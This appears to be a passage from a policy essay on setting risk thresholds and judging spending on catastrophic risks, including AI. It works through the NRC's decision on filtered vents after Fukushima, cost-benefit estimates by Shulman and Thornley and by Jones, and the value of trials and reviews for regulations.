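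The scope of a limit can matter as much as its level. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total is about the same, but a launch company can now accept more of one danger if it reduces another. With AI, regulators also have to decide whether a company's limit covers all the risk or only what its own system adds. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies are allowed to treat their rivals' systems as part of the background, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

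Someone also has to choose the risk limit, and regulators in other fields have chosen very different ones. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This may suit uncertain estimates better than a single limit, because a small error near a single limit can reverse the decision.

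In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. AI companies mostly define it for themselves, and California's law leaves that choice with them. Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts audit each developer's risk model before regulators rely on it. They object to relying on capability scores because these leave out attackers and their targets, so a score can inform a risk estimate but can't replace one.

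That is a good objection, but experts' forecasts of a human-caused epidemic were so far apart that almost any limit a regulator chose would have fallen between them. It may also be impossible to meet both a firm limit and a deadline if safety research turns out to be unproductive, as in Gan's model. For now, it seems better to use risk models first to choose capability limits, and then tests to enforce them.

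### Filtered vents after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC had to weigh a calculated benefit against one that was harder to measure. Reactors of the Fukushima type have small containment buildings. In an accident, operators may have to vent steam to stop the pressure from breaking the containment, and if the fuel has melted, the steam carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent can trap most of this material, and several European countries had already installed them. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filters for the 31 American reactors with similar containments, at a cost of around $15 million each.

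The staff acknowledged that the quantified benefits alone did not exceed the costs. They fell short because the models estimated a very low probability of core damage. Suppose a core melts once in 50,000 reactor-years and a reactor has 25 years left to run. The chance that it will need the filter is about 0.05%, so spending $15 million on the filter is worthwhile only if it would prevent at least $30 billion of damage in an accident.

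The staff also based their recommendation on defence in depth, the practice of keeping several layers of protection in case one fails or analysts have misjudged it. It was reasonable to consider this so soon after Fukushima, where an earthquake and a tsunami had together defeated several layers. The NRC's own 2005 estimate of blackout risk had excluded earthquakes and floods. If a core actually melts once in 5,000 reactor-years, the filter has to prevent only $3 billion of damage per meltdown to justify its cost. But defence in depth sets no limit on how many layers to require, so the same argument would support a second filter behind the first.

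In March 2013 the NRC's commissioners ordered the plants to install vents that would keep working after the fuel had melted, but asked the staff to study filters further as part of a possible new rule. Plants were also preparing to pump water onto melted fuel, which would reduce the release and leave less radioactive material for a filter to capture.

The later study compared the options with the NRC's safety goals. One of these goals is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer, or about two in a million a year. The estimated risk was already far below that, so no filter could improve it much by this measure. In August 2015 the commissioners dropped the proposed rule.

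The NRC used its goals to decide whether to require more equipment, not whether a particular plant could operate. Koessler and colleagues recommend this kind of indirect use of a threshold. The resulting decision depends heavily on what the threshold measures. Fukushima's radiation caused few if any immediate deaths, but it contaminated a large area and drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. A goal about cancer deaths gives little weight to contamination and displacement, which are the harms a filter would do most to prevent.

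### Spending plans with an assumed effect

Some arguments for spending on catastrophic risks assume how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today. They propose a set of measures costing less than $400 billion and assume these would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

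Such a catastrophe would kill about 330 million Americans, so the assumed cut would save 330,000 lives on average. American agencies typically value each life saved at $10 million or more when they assess rules. At $10 million per life, and without discounting later benefits, the measures are worth $3.3 trillion, more than eight times their cost.

Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. They draw on published estimates of the danger, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. Spread evenly, Ord's estimate comes to about 1.8% a decade, and Shulman and Thornley's measures would have to remove about a twentieth of that. Nobody has measured the effect of such measures on the risk of extinction.

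The package breaks even at a cut of about 0.012 points, so it would still be worth its cost if the effect were eight times smaller than assumed, but not if it were ten times smaller. The calculation also evaluates the measures only as a package. If better vaccines and protective equipment provided nearly all of the benefit, the other measures could waste money while the package as a whole still passed. Each measure should therefore have to pass its own cost-benefit test.

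Charles Jones asks a similar question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from what people will pay for safety. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending more than 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

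Spending probably wouldn't eliminate the risk, so Jones assumes in his model that it reduces the risk with diminishing returns and that some risk remains however much a country spends. No data exist on how effective the spending would be, so he tries many combinations of values. He finds that most of them justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even when future generations are given no weight.

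A break-even calculation shows how much this depends on the assumptions. Output per person is about $86,000, so spending 1% of it for 20 years costs each person about $17,000.

| Risk of death over 20 years | Value of removing it, per person | Cut needed to justify 1% of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | 1.7% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 17% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 172% |

If the risk is 1%, the spending must remove about a sixth of it to be justified, which is plausible but far from certain. If the risk is 0.1%, even removing all of it would not justify the spending. Most of the combinations Jones included support the spending, but that share depends on which combinations Jones chose, so it doesn't show that the spending is probably justified.

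Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This is useful evidence of what a country will pay to avoid deaths, but it isn't evidence about AI safety spending, because people understood and could measure how staying at home reduced infections.

Both works make a stronger case for spending something than for spending any particular amount. Shulman and Thornley's conclusion has a wide margin for error because it requires only a small absolute cut in a risk they consider large. Jones's conclusion has a much narrower margin if the risk is 1%, and someone who doubts that spending can reduce the risk from AI has little reason to accept it.

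### When more information is worth its cost

A regulator who can't estimate a rule's effect may be able to learn it by collecting data. Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider postponing a decision while they do so, and to weigh what they would learn against the cost of the delay. The value of the information is how much it would improve the expected result by leading to better decisions.

Take the rule that costs $200 million a year, with an expected yearly loss of $1 billion. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that the rule would cut the risk by 10% or by 40%. The average is 25%, so the rule passes the break-even test. But if the true figure is 10%, it loses $100 million a year, and if the true figure is 40%, it gains $200 million. Over ten years, ignoring discounting and the cost of any study, the options are as follows:

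| Approach | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule and keep it | $500 million |
| Run a small two-year trial, then adopt the rule if it works | $800 million |
| Apply the rule to half of the risk, then extend or drop it after two years | $850 million |
| Adopt the rule everywhere, then keep or drop it after two years | $900 million |

The built-in review in the last row adds $400 million compared with keeping the rule whatever happens, so the regulator should pay up to that much for it. This assumes the review always finds the right answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, it adds $160 million.

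Adopting the rule everywhere may also make its effect impossible to measure, because no comparison group remains, and the review would then add nothing. The phased version is worth $50 million less than full adoption with a perfect review, but it provides a comparison group by exempting sites that account for half of the risk, ideally chosen at random, for two years.

A trial becomes the best choice when firms can't recover their costs. Suppose half of the rule's ten-year cost is $1 billion of equipment that firms must buy at the start. If the rule turns out to cut the risk by only 10%, dropping it after two years saves $100 million a year in running costs but gives up the same amount in benefits, so the review gains nothing and the expected net benefit stays at $500 million. A trial raises the expected net benefit to $700 million because firms avoid buying equipment for a rule that doesn't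 work.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, the rule needs to cut the risk by only 2% to break even, so the regulator should adopt it whether it actually cuts the risk by 10% or 40%. Waiting two years for a trial would then cost $4.6 billion in expected net benefits. This is the best argument for acting early against a large risk, but it holds only if the regulator is confident that the rule does at least some good.

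For rare catastrophes, a trial or review has to measure something more frequent, such as how often a barrier fails or how long testers need to get past a filter, and the regulator has to decide beforehand what result would count as success. The NRC's review of the station blackout rule recommended stating such goals in measurable terms. The law should also specify what happens if the evidence is unclear. If a rule expires unless a review shows that it works, an inconclusive review ends a rule that may be preventing disasters. But firms may go on paying for a useless rule if it stays in force until a review shows that it has failed. When the required reduction in risk is small and the possible loss is enormous, wrongly keeping a rule usually does less harm than wrongly ending it.
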